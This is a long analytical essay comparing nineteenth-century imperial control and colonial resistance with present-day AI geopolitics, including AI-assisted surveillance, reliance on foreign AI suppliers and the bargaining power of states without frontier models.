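A state could avoid most of the work of governing by leaving a local ruler in place and controlling only what it cared about. The treaties China signed after the First Opium War are known as the unequal treaties because China gave up rights that it did not receive in return. They held import duties to about 5 percent and let foreigners in the treaty ports answer to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. A "most favoured nation" clause gave each power any privilege that China later granted to another.

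Foreigners also ran China's maritime customs service, which collected the duties. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman employed by the Chinese government, headed it from 1863. The service collected revenue for Beijing honestly and reliably, which is one reason it lasted, but it also gave foreign creditors a dependable income to lend against. Britain got low tariffs and legal protection for its merchants without having to govern hundreds of millions of people. China did not recover control of its tariffs until about 1930.

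Egypt's creditors went further. The country's ruler, Ismail, borrowed to build railways, canals and palaces, and owed about £90 million when he suspended payments in 1876. Representatives of the European bondholders then took charge of the revenues set aside for the debt, while a British and a French controller supervised the rest of the budget. In 1878 a Briton became finance minister and a Frenchman minister of public works. When Ismail dismissed them the next year, Britain and France persuaded his overlord, the Ottoman sultan, to depose him. The settlement of 1880 gave the creditors about half of Egypt's revenue.

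This control had cost Britain and France little, but it depended on an Egyptian government that Egyptians would obey. Spending cuts had put army officers on half pay, and taxpayers could see that their money was going to foreign creditors. In 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi led a movement against the ruler and his foreign advisers. Britain bombarded Alexandria in July 1882, defeated Urabi's army in September and stayed for decades. Informal control had weakened the Egyptian government it relied on, and Britain replaced that control with an occupation.

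### Why states began to lose guerrilla wars

Modern states have far more technology than Lugard or Hart had, yet they are worse at defeating rebels. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Each was a guerrilla war with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. A state counts as winning only if it destroyed the rebel organisation or made no political concessions, so the percentages below treat draws as failures.

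| | Wars won before the First World War | Wars won after it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81 percent | 40 percent |
| Other states | 80 percent | 33 percent |

The early list is surely incomplete. Lyall and Wilson think it may leave out rebels whom states wiped out, in which case the real decline would be steeper.

Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanised armies struggle against rebels because of how they are supplied. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, demanded or stole most of their food locally, and so learned the language, the feuds and who could be trusted. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, needs many of its soldiers to run and repair machines, and often lives on large bases. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation". Soldiers who can't tell rebels from their neighbours punish the wrong people, who then have more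 reason to join the rebels.

Lyall and Wilson first compared wars before and after 1917. States did much worse in the later period, but so much else changed that this is weak evidence about vehicles. For a better test, they compared states after 1917 by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the whole army. A state in the most mechanised quarter was about half as likely to win as one in the least mechanised quarter, after they allowed for terrain, foreign support for the rebels and other causes. The result held when they compared wars within the same decade. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103.

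The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 7 percent fall to an 89 percent fall. Mechanisation alone hardly helps to predict which states won. The measure of mechanisation covers a state's entire army, including tanks that may never have been near the rebellion. Governments may also send helicopters to the wars that are already hardest to win, so the low success rate doesn't prove that helicopters make winning less likely.

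To see whether information was the reason, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols a day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers lost | 84 | 34 |

The 101st Airborne Division, with 20,000 soldiers, sent out at least twice as many patrols per soldier as the 4th Infantry Division, whose patrol figure covers a task force of 35,000. Iraqis gave the 101st no tips in May 2003 and about 370 a week in January 2004. The army's inspector general found that soldiers of the 4th were "grabbing whole villages" because they could not tell who mattered. The boundary between the divisions split the town of Sharqat, and its mayor asked for the 101st to take charge of the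 whole town.

The comparison makes the argument plausible, but the 4th may have had a harder job, since its area included Saddam Hussein's home region. Wilson had also been a planner for the 101st, and only 25 soldiers and marines took part in the survey. The 101st's success was fragile. Informants drew back as its departure approached, and in November 2004, after a smaller force had replaced it, insurgents attacked Mosul and most of the city's police deserted. The 101st also took more casualties to get its information, which a government worried about opinion at home may not accept.

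MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that politics changed more than warfare did between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In his account, nineteenth-century colonial governments had firm support at home, little interference from other powers, plenty of local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles, so they had time to recover from setbacks. In the twentieth century, they faced apathetic publics and hostile superpowers, collaborators deserted them, and they had less choice about where to fight. Colonial rule had also become less profitable and less legitimate.

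Several of Lyall and Wilson's own results support MacDonald's argument. Before 1918 foreign occupiers did no worse than other governments, but afterwards occupation cut a state's chance of winning by 59 percent. Material power helped states to win in the earlier period and had no clear effect in the later one. Rebels with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border were also much harder to defeat. But states that were not great powers suffered almost the same decline, and many of them had no colonies. MacDonald's argument also doesn't explain why more mechanised armies did worse than others in the same decade.

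Politics probably explains more of the long decline in occupiers' success, while mechanisation may explain some of the difference between one modern army and another. Local collaborators matter to both explanations because they provide information as well as political support. An army on an isolated base may never meet people willing to help it, but if almost nobody wants to help, sending soldiers out on foot won't produce many informants. If occupiers lose mainly because they lack information, better AI might reverse the trend, but it can do much less about a population that rejects the occupier's right to rule.

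### Could AI do the intermediaries' work?

Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technological shortcut could replace the local knowledge soldiers gained on foot. AI makes that less certain. Their study found that after 1945 states did worse against insurgents where people spoke more languages, and AI can now translate a conversation or a captured document in seconds. It can also get through far more of both than any intelligence staff.

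Israel's surveillance of Palestinians is the clearest recent example. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud and aimed to capture a million calls an hour. If each call lasted two minutes, about 33,000 people would have to be listening at any moment to hear them all. Earlier that year the same outlets reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that officers could ask questions about what the unit had collected.

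Other governments have similar ambitions. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. The request shows what at least one official wanted, but not that such a system was built. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explained why his company would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. He warned that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of any person's life.

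More information does not guarantee better judgement. Israel watched Gaza closely before Hamas attacked in October 2023, and its intelligence officers had obtained a copy of the attack plan more than a year earlier but dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. Some British officers made a similar mistake in 1857 when they underrated the anger over the cartridges.

Even an accurate system will flag many innocent people when insurgents are rare. About 3.4 million people lived in the 4th Infantry Division's area. Suppose 3,000 of them were insurgents, and a system flagged 90 percent of the insurgents and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 2,700 insurgents and about 34,000 innocent people, so 93 percent of its suspects would be innocent. Even if it flagged only 0.1 percent of everyone else, more than half of its suspects would be innocent. An army that arrested everyone on the list would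 repeat the 4th's mistake on a larger scale. A more careful army could use the list to decide where to investigate, but it would still need people who could check it.

AI could relieve the shortage of staff more easily than the shortage of trust. A model can answer letters, check tax returns and draft rulings for millions of people, which would give each of them far more than two minutes of official attention a year. Albania has promoted this idea more than any other country. Diella, an AI assistant its government developed with Microsoft, began helping citizens obtain official documents in early 2025. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, named it the minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. In December prosecutors accused the head of the state agency behind Diella of rigging tenders. People still decided what information the system received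 and what to do with its advice.

An AI model lacks the standing of an emir whose family has ruled for generations. The warrant chiefs of southeastern Nigeria held office and kept records, but many of their neighbours thought they had no right to do either. A foreign government that ruled through software would start with the same problem. It would still need people to make arrests and guard prisons, and much of its data would come from phone companies, banks and land registries that local people run.

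AI may do more to change how a ruler uses intermediaries than to make them unnecessary. A district officer governing 750,000 people could rarely tell whether a village accountant was falsifying the books. A model could compare the accounts with satellite images of the fields and with bank payments, and flag what didn't match. That would weaken the intermediary's main source of bargaining power, knowledge the ruler lacked. Such checks would be most useful to a government ruling its own people, or to a foreign power that supplied and supervised a friendly one.

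### Foreign AI services and informal empire

That kind of supervision would be much like informal empire, but most governments that buy foreign AI services have not accepted any such supervision. They buy the services because American companies in particular have the chips and the best models, and few other suppliers can match their scale.

Some features of the arrangement do resemble Hart's customs service. A government may come to rely on a foreign supplier for its daily work because the service works well. The supplier sets the terms of use, may hold sensitive data and can withdraw its service, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off some of Unit 8200's access. A ministry that has dismissed the clerks who used to do the work will find it hard to refuse new terms.

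The United States has already tied access to its technology to other countries' tax policies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes on American technology companies. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its own digital services tax after he broke off trade talks over it. The unequal treaties also limited China's power to tax, to the benefit of foreign firms. Canada, however, was protecting a trade agreement with its largest customer and faced no military threat.

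The first argument against the comparison is that a cloud contract usually fails Headrick's test for imperialism, since the government that signs it has chosen the service and can let the contract end. The contract does not let American consuls try the country's court cases or creditors appoint its finance minister. The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which an instrument of American empire would be unlikely to do.

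Customers can also buy from a rival supplier, whether American or Chinese, or download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A supplier that can't monitor a model or switch it off has much less hold over the people who use it. Competition between suppliers is a weaker protection than running a model independently. Nineteenth-century China dealt with many rival powers, but the most favoured nation clause in its treaties gave all of them the privileges that any one of them obtained. AI suppliers have no such clause and do compete on price, but customers would gain little if the suppliers' governments all demanded the same concessions.

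A rich country with its own data centres and several suppliers is better described as dependent than as colonised. The comparison with colonial rule is stronger for a poor country that runs its tax office, police files and courts on one foreign company's models and has no staff who could do the work without them. If that country's government stopped paying, the most the company could do is switch off the service. Egypt's creditors, by contrast, gained control of its budget because Britain and France were willing to remove its ruler for them.

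## How weaker societies resisted without catching up

Egypt's army had breech-loading rifles and modern German artillery when Britain invaded in 1882, but Britain conquered the country in two months. Other societies with much poorer weapons held out for decades. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick finds these societies more interesting than the countries that tried to copy Western technology, because they fought back with simple or local tools. They didn't narrow the technological gap, but each found a way to make part of the invader's advantage useless.

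### Mobility and terrain

The Mapuche of southern Chile lived in scattered communities that chose war leaders when they needed them, so the Spaniards had no emperor to capture and no capital or tax system to take over. The Mapuche also bred captured horses, and by the late sixteenth century they had cavalry to match the Spaniards'. In December 1598 they killed the Spanish governor at Curalaba, and by 1604 Spain had lost its seven towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a border in 1641.

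This resistance brought the Mapuche generations of raiding, and from 1608 Spain let its settlers enslave Mapuche captives. Independent Chile conquered the region between 1861 and 1883. It wanted the land for farming, and it now had railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles. Argentina was conquering the plains across the Andes at the same time, so the Mapuche lost the place where they had traded and taken refuge.

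In Afghanistan, the mountains greatly helped the local population resist Britain. Britain occupied Kabul in 1839 and paid the tribes along the road to India to keep the passes open. It cut the payments in 1841, and the tribes closed the road. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left Kabul through the snow for Jalalabad, 90 miles away. Afghans fired down on them with long-barrelled muskets that outranged the British ones, and in the gorges the British could make little use of their drill or artillery. Within a week the column was destroyed, and only one Briton, a surgeon, had reached Jalalabad.

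Another British army arrived that autumn, burned Kabul's great bazaar and left. Britain invaded again in 1878 and controlled Afghanistan's foreign policy until 1919, but it never governed the country. It could defeat Afghan armies, but holding the passes afterwards cost more than the country was worth to a government that mainly wanted to keep Russia away from India.

### Earthworks against artillery

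Māori fought British and colonial troops in New Zealand in a series of wars between 1845 and 1872. They built a new kind of pā, or fortified position, to withstand artillery. NZHistory describes the best-known one, Gate Pā, where about 250 defenders faced 1,700 men under General Duncan Cameron on 29 April 1864. Cameron's guns, the largest of which fired 110-pound shells, bombarded it for eight hours and killed 15 people at most. The designer, Pene Taka Tuaia, had roofed the trenches with timber and earth and dug many small bunkers instead of a few large ones, so a shell breaking into one would kill few people.

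When 300 men stormed the breach, the defenders shot them from hidden trenches, sometimes from below. Cameron sent in 300 more, who crowded into the same narrow gap before the whole force fled. The British had 35 men killed and 75 wounded, about twice the estimated Māori losses. The historian James Belich thought the defenders had set a trap. According to The Spinoff, later authors disagree, though one defender recalled that they had orders to hold their fire until a signal.

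The defenders slipped away that night, and the British captured an empty fort. But a pā took time to build. Simons, in *The Battles of Gate Pā and Te Ranga 1864*, says the British made a mistake by allowing the defenders so much time before Gate Pā. Seven weeks later, at Te Ranga, the British attacked before the new fortifications were ready and killed more than 100 Māori, including their leader, Rāwiri Puhirake (Keenan 2016, *New Zealand Wars*).

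Earthworks cancelled Britain's advantage in guns but not its advantages in numbers and supply. Māori fighters had farms to tend, whereas Britain paid its soldiers all year round. Te Ara estimates that the wars killed about 2,000 Māori who fought the Crown, 560 British and colonial troops, and 250 Māori who fought for the Crown. About 2.5 of the Crown's opponents died for each death on the Crown's side, a far better ratio than opponents of colonial armies usually achieved. The Crown still confiscated about a million hectares of land, some of which it later returned.

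### Samori Touré's long retreat

Samori Touré ruled an empire in the savannas inland from Sierra Leone and fought the French, with pauses for treaties, from 1882 to 1898. Gueye and Boahen (2021), in *Initiatives et résistances africaines en Afrique occidentale de 1880 à 1914*, describe how he bought European rifles and studied which ones suited his needs. He chose the French Gras rifle and its repeating version because their cartridges withstood damp, and his blacksmiths learned to copy both in every detail. By 1893 he had about 6,000 quick-firing rifles.

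Samori's men also learned to shoot. A French officer, Étienne Péroz, had written that they could hit nothing beyond thirty paces. But in the campaign of 1891–92 he came under accurate fire from 700 yards, according to *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898* (1966).

Samori never had artillery, so he gave up defending walls and attacked French columns on the move. In January 1892 Colonel Humbert invaded with 1,300 riflemen and 3,000 porters. Samori met him with 2,500 picked men and lost about 1,000 of them, while the French lost about 100. This ten-to-one ratio was far better than the Khalifa's at Omdurman, but Samori could not sustain many more such losses, and he decided to stop fighting battles of this kind.

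Samori ordered civilians to leave, stripped the country of anything the French could use and moved his whole state east. By January 1896 he had built a second empire in the interior of what is now Ivory Coast and Ghana. He was exploiting the French need for supplies, since a column that found no food along its route had to carry it. The retreat was terrible for the people in its path. Samori's army destroyed the trading town of Kong in 1897, and he sold captives to pay for guns and horses.

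The French cut Samori Touré's supply routes from the coast one after another, and the British closed in from the other side. A French force surprised and captured him in September 1898, while he was heading for Liberia with nowhere else left to go.

King Béhanzin of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, had better weapons than Samori but lasted a much shorter time. In 1891 and 1892 he bought 1,700 quick-firing rifles, six Krupp cannon and five machine guns from German firms. His army of about 12,000 then tried to block the French advance on his capital. About 2,000 of his soldiers died, compared with 77 French, and the capital fell within two months. Béhanzin had less room to retreat than Samori because Dahomey was smaller and closer to the coast, but his new weapons did not make up for fighting where the French wanted him to.

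### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence largely by making concessions. In 1855 King Mongkut signed a treaty that capped import and export duties at 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered its land east of the Mekong. French troops also occupied the district of Chanthaburi until 1905, as Sablon Du Corail and Smithies record in *The French army and Siam, 1893–1914*.

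Hopper's *Why Thailand was never colonized* gives much of the credit for Thailand's independence to Mongkut and his son Chulalongkorn, who reformed the country and presented it to Europeans as a civilised state. Burma is a difficult case for this view because it had an old literature, telegraph lines and modern schools, yet Britain annexed the last of it in 1885. Hopper replies that Burma's reforms began only after Britain had started conquering it.

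The British and French archives suggest a less flattering reason for Siam's survival: its independence served British interests. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) found that Britain had most of Siam's trade and did not want a French army on the border of its Indian empire. Britain still refused to send ships to help Siam in 1893. In 1896 Britain and France negotiated an agreement, without Siam, to stay out of the Chao Phraya valley, the core of the kingdom. A senior British official later said that the agreement did not oblige them to defend even the valley.

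Siamese diplomats had some influence because Britain feared losing Siam to France. In July 1894 a rumour reached London that a Siamese prince was negotiating a French protectorate, and by August the alarmed foreign secretary was reconsidering his whole policy. Jeshurun thinks British officials suspected the Siamese foreign ministry of planting such stories.

This influence shrank as the two empires settled their differences. In 1893 Britain threatened war to keep France out of Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces near Bangkok. France took both in 1907, according to Country Studies. Two years later Siam gave Britain its rights over four Malay states. In return, Siam got legal authority over British subjects and a £4 million railway loan, according to *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations 1900–1909*. Hopper estimates that Siam lost about 40 percent of its territory between 1893 and 1909.

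### Delay and survival

| Who resisted | Main period | What they cancelled | Position in 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapuche | 1598–1883 | Spanish cavalry; the capture of a ruler | Under Chilean and Argentine rule |
| Afghans | 1839–42 | Supply lines, drill and artillery | Self-governing; Britain controlled foreign policy |
| Māori | 1845–72 | Artillery | Under British rule |
| Samori Touré | 1882–98 | French supply | Under French rule |
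| Siam | 1855–1909 | Each empire's freedom to annex it | Independent, with about 40 percent less land |

These are among the most successful cases, and three of the five still ended in annexation. In West Africa, Gueye and Boahen count only Liberia as uncolonised by 1914. Afghanistan and Siam both lay between rival empires, which suggests that rivalry protected states better than any way of fighting did, but only if both empires preferred a buffer to a shared border. Samori's state also lay between rivals, the British and the French. He offered it to Britain as a protectorate, and later tried to set the two powers against each other by ceding France a territory that Britain wanted, but neither plan worked.

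### Why resistance succeeded more often after 1945

Great powers won guerrilla wars only about half as often after the First World War as before it. One large change after 1945 was that rival powers gave resisters weapons. Samori had to pay for his rifles in gold, ivory and enslaved people, and in 1890 European governments agreed to keep modern guns out of most of Africa. North Vietnam got its weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and Afghan guerrillas got anti-aircraft missiles from the United States from 1986. The stronger side could not easily stop these supplies. The United States feared that invading North Vietnam would bring China into the war, whereas France had not risked war with Britain when it cut Samori's supply routes.

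Political goals changed too. Samori and his neighbour Ahmadu were defending empires, and some of their subjects wanted to be rid of them. The French encouraged revolts by the Bambara, whom Ahmadu's father had conquered. After 1945, most resisters demanded the kind of nation-state that other governments were ready to recognise. In Algeria, France fenced off the Tunisian border in 1957 and had broken most of the rebel units inside the country by 1960, but it still left in 1962. The rebels had support at the United Nations, and they needed only to survive until French voters gave up.

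In Malaya, where these changes were missing, communist guerrillas fought from the forest between 1948 and 1960 and lost. They got little help from abroad and drew most of their recruits from the Chinese minority. Britain granted independence in 1957, which took away their most popular cause.

### What states without frontier AI can bargain with

States without frontier AI today have one advantage that Samori lacked, because they still sell the leading AI states things those states cannot make themselves. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory used with those chips. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who studies middle powers, argued in June 2026 that governments should stop American investors from buying up such companies. He would also protect ordinary factories. An AI model may design a medicine,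 but people still have to test it and build the plant that makes it.

An embargo on chipmaking machines would work slowly, because the machines already in use would keep running for some time. The Dutch government also does not have sole control over ASML's exports. The United States can block the company's sales because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and the Dutch government has already limited exports to China under American pressure.

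Minerals gave China leverage in 2025, when its limits on rare-earth exports helped bring the United States to a trade truce. But China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and has advanced AI of its own. Ukraine, which had far less to offer, gave the United States a share of its future mineral income in April 2025 but did not get the security guarantee it wanted.

Countries with spare energy can offer sites for data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a giant American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi and expected large supplies of American chips in return. Leicht suggests making such deals with companies, on condition that they also sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington if it tried to cut off the host's access.

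African rulers tried similar pressure. Latjor, the ruler of Kayor in Senegal, refused to let the French build a railway across his country. He also banned his people from growing peanuts, believing that the French would leave if they couldn't get any. In December 1882 the French sent troops and put his cousin on the throne. Béhanzin did better in 1890, when his soldiers destroyed the palm trees around Porto Novo. The French made peace that October and promised him 20,000 francs a year, but they conquered his kingdom two years later. Withholding something can win concessions, but it also gives the stronger side a reason to seize the source. A railway route or a mine is easier to seize than a company like ASML, whose value lies in its engineers and thousands of suppliers.

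### Coalitions and rival suppliers

Leicht has also costed a more ambitious plan, in which the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would build a frontier model together. He estimates it would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, which is roughly 0.4 percent of the members' combined output and less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

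The coalition's members could afford the project, but Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. It would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding tools. Washington could refuse to supply either, so the members would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips. Leicht also expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to prefer their own deals with the United States, and without South Korea the coalition would lose much of its leverage over memory.

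France defeated its West African opponents by dealing with them separately. In the spring of 1887 it signed treaties with both Samori and Ahmadu while it was fighting a third leader, Mamadou Lamine. After beating Lamine, it attacked Ahmadu in 1889 and Samori in 1891. Samori and Ahmadu had sensible reasons to sign, since each had enemies closer to home. A country that accepts good terms from the United States while its neighbours are still negotiating is in much the same position.

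A state can play the United States and China against each other without joining a coalition. The Emirati company G42 got American approval partly by cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers, so those ties were most valuable as a concession. Malaysia had less freedom to do this. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then withdrew the statement a day later. As in Siam, the tactic works only if both powers want the country and can't agree on how to share it.

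### Cheap weapons

A state can also make an attacker suffer heavy losses. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that useful military AI often needs little computing power. Ukraine has deployed large numbers of models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on small processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. The paper also describes a Chinese dataset for training a system to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

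They criticize the American habit of judging AI's danger by the amount of compute. Their examples do show that small military AI models can be dangerous, but not how many more targets those models hit or whether such weapons would stop an opponent that also had frontier AI. Ukraine's wider record is encouraging for weaker states, though. It has destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars with attack drones that cost a few hundred. Although it had almost no navy, it also used missiles and drone boats to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea.

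Cheap weapons can still depend on foreign supply. Nvidia makes the processors in Gupta and Reddie's example, and many drone motors and batteries come from China. A country that assembles its own drones may be unable to make the chips inside them, just as Samori's smiths could copy a rifle but not a cannon. Foreign help can also be withdrawn, as when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025.

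### If the leader needs less from others

Several of these levers would weaken if AI let the leader make more at home. Control of data-centre sites would probably weaken first, because many countries can offer land and power. Control of chipmaking equipment is a stronger lever today, but it depends on engineering knowledge, which a leader with very capable AI would be best placed to reproduce. That could still take years, since even a perfect design needs factories and testing. A mineral deposit can't be copied, but the leader could look for others, find substitutes or take the deposit by force.

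Rivalry between the leaders would protect weaker countries for longer, because the United States would have a reason to keep a country out of China's control even if it wanted nothing the country produced. This protection would disappear if either leader fell far behind the other or the two agreed on spheres of influence.

If a weaker state can make or store its own weapons, its most durable source of leverage is the ability to inflict heavy losses on an invader, because this works even when the leading state needs nothing from it. It protects the weaker state's territory but not its income. The leading state could leave the country alone, much as Spain left the Mapuche beyond the Biobío, and stop trading with it. The country's independence may also end when the leading state finds a use for its land, as Chile did with Mapuche land.

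States whose leverage is likely to weaken therefore have reason to trade it early for something they can keep, such as factories, trained engineers or the right to run models on their own hardware. Siam did this in 1909, when it gave up distant territories it could barely control in return for legal authority at home and money for a railway.

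## How gaps close, and how leaders try to keep them open

A country that buys its weapons depends on the seller for ammunition, spare parts and the next model. Once it can copy the weapons, it no longer needs the seller, but it still has to wait for others to improve them. To keep up on its own, it has to make weapons in quantity and improve them itself, which takes engineers, factories and money. In the nineteenth century, Ethiopia mostly bought its weapons, while Egypt and Japan tried to build their own arms industries.

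### Ethiopia's rifles

Menelik II had been collecting guns for years before he became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, paying in ivory, gold and coffee. Some of the guns came from French traders on the Red Sea coast and some from Italy, which hoped to use him against the previous emperor. That year he signed a treaty with Italy that made Ethiopia a protectorate in the Italian text but not in the Amharic. He later renounced it, and by 1895 the two countries were at war.

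On 1 March 1896 General Oreste Baratieri advanced on Menelik's army near Adwa. Both armies were running out of food, and the government in Rome was pressing Baratieri to act. Estimates of the armies' sizes vary, especially for the Ethiopian side.

| | Ethiopia | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | about 100,000 | about 17,700, including some 7,000 Eritreans |
| Rifles | about 80,000 | one for nearly every soldier |
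| Artillery pieces | about 40 | 56 |
| Killed | 4,000 to 7,000 | about 6,000 |

At Adwa the Ethiopians also captured about 3,000 men and all the Italian guns. The two sides lost roughly equal numbers, whereas at Omdurman two years later the Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 200 men for each one it lost. Most of Menelik's riflemen had breech-loaders not much worse than the Italians' own, so his larger numbers mattered a great deal. Under Lanchester's square law, 80,000 riflemen have about twenty times the strength of 17,700 equally effective ones. Baratieri also ruined what chance he had by marching his brigades through the mountains at night with poor maps. They lost touch with each other, and the Ethiopians beat them one at a time.

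Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, although it kept Eritrea. Ethiopia still could not make modern weapons in quantity. When Italy prepared to invade again in 1935, Britain and France stopped licensing arms exports to both countries. This did little harm to Italy because it made its own weapons. Ethiopia had about a dozen aircraft, hardly any of them fit for combat, against hundreds of Italian ones, and Italy also used mustard gas. Italian troops took the capital in seven months. Menelik's purchases had kept Ethiopia independent for forty years, but the country still relied on foreign sellers when the technology changed.

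### Why Japan succeeded and Egypt did not

Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer who became ruler of Egypt in 1805, began building an arms industry half a century before Japan did. He made peasants sell their cotton to the state at low prices, then resold it to Europe. The profits paid for French instructors, an arsenal in Cairo, a dockyard at Alexandria, about thirty cotton mills and an army of more than 100,000 conscripts. His troops defeated the Ottoman sultan's army in 1832 and again in 1839.

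Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia then intervened to save the sultan. British and Austrian warships bombarded Muhammad Ali's garrisons on the Syrian coast in 1840. The settlement of 1841 left him Egypt but limited his army to 18,000 men. The army had been the factories' main customer, so many factories now had little to make. A trade treaty that Britain had signed with the sultan in 1838 also banned the state monopolies that paid for the programme and held import duties to 5 percent.

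The factories were already in trouble before that. Egypt had no coal and little wood, so oxen turned most of the machinery. Managers relied on forced labour, and few Egyptians knew how to repair the imported machines. Some peasants blinded themselves in one eye or cut off a finger to escape conscription. Cotton prices fell in the mid-1830s, and several mills were idle by the end of the decade.

The government that took power in Japan in 1868 also had treaties that limited its import duties to about 5 percent, so tariff limits alone can't explain Egypt's failure. The new rulers abolished the lords' domains in 1871. Within two years they had introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a land tax payable in cash, which gave the state a steady income. By the mid-1870s they employed about 500 foreign engineers, teachers and officers, at great expense, and they replaced them with Japanese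 graduates as soon as they could.

A state that can copy a weapon may still be unable to make it in large numbers. Samori Touré's blacksmiths, working by hand, made only about a dozen copies of the French Gras rifle a week. In Japan, an army officer named Murata Tsuneyoshi borrowed from the Gras and a Dutch rifle to design one that the army adopted in 1880. A state arsenal in Tokyo then made enough of them to arm most of the troops who defeated China in 1894–95.

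Heavy industry took much longer. All four Japanese battleships that fought Russia's fleet at Tsushima in 1905 came from British yards. Japan launched its first home-built battleship the next year, about forty years after French engineers began building its first modern dockyard, and still imported many of the parts. By 1929 some technology was moving from Japan to Britain. Platt Brothers, a British company that had sold Japan spinning machines, bought the rights to a Japanese automatic loom.

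Japan's state factories lost money too, but in the 1880s the government could sell many of them to private buyers who made them profitable. Egypt had few such buyers, and it had less coal and fewer literate people than Japan. These differences probably mattered more than the treaty of 1841, though nobody can know whether Muhammad Ali would have solved his problems with more time. Japan had more time. No foreign power limited the size of its army, and Britain, which wanted a counterweight to Russia in Asia, sold it warships and became its ally in 1902.

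### The Brussels Act of 1890

European governments made a joint attempt to stop Africans from getting modern guns. Seventeen states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, signed the General Act of the Brussels Conference in July 1890. Its articles on firearms covered Africa from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, along with islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. The main terms were:

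- Nobody could import rifles or other modern guns into the zone, or ammunition for them, except under the exemptions below.
- Governments could import them for their own forces, and could license individuals such as travellers to carry them for personal use.
- Traders could still sell flintlock muskets and coarse gunpowder, but only from government warehouses and not in districts where people raided for slaves.
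- The restrictions would last for twelve years and then renew every two years unless a government objected.

The stated purpose was to suppress the slave trade, and this was more than a pretext. Raiders did use imported guns, and campaigners in Europe had pressed for action. But officials were also thinking about conquest. In 1888 Britain's consul-general at Zanzibar warned that unless someone checked the arms trade, Europeans would have to pacify a huge population armed with first-class breech-loaders. Governments were exempt, so colonial armies could keep buying the guns they denied to their opponents.

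Ethiopia kept importing arms with European help. Italy sponsored its accession to the Act, so Menelik could import arms as the head of a recognised state. After the two countries fell out, France kept the trade open through Djibouti, well inside the zone, because a strong Ethiopia would obstruct Italy and Britain. Smugglers used ports that the Act didn't cover. Muscat, in Arabia, became a large arms market, and its dealers shipped rifles to the Somali coast under the French flag.

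The ban worked better where one government controlled the coast and wanted to enforce it. Samori lost his supply of breech-loaders from Sierra Leone in the early 1890s, after the British authorities there began enforcing the Act. The Act did not stop the arms trade across the continent, but it made rifles scarcer and more expensive for rulers without the support of a friendly power.

### How far the followers in AI are behind

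In AI, the nearest equivalent of a rifle that anyone can buy is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag at release by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release.

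Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. So although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, the open-weight lag does not measure how far China trails the United States. China's closed models could also be better than its open ones.

Other estimates of the general lag are a little longer. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can do, and gets 4.4 months. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means the leader can do tasks about 1.7 times as long.

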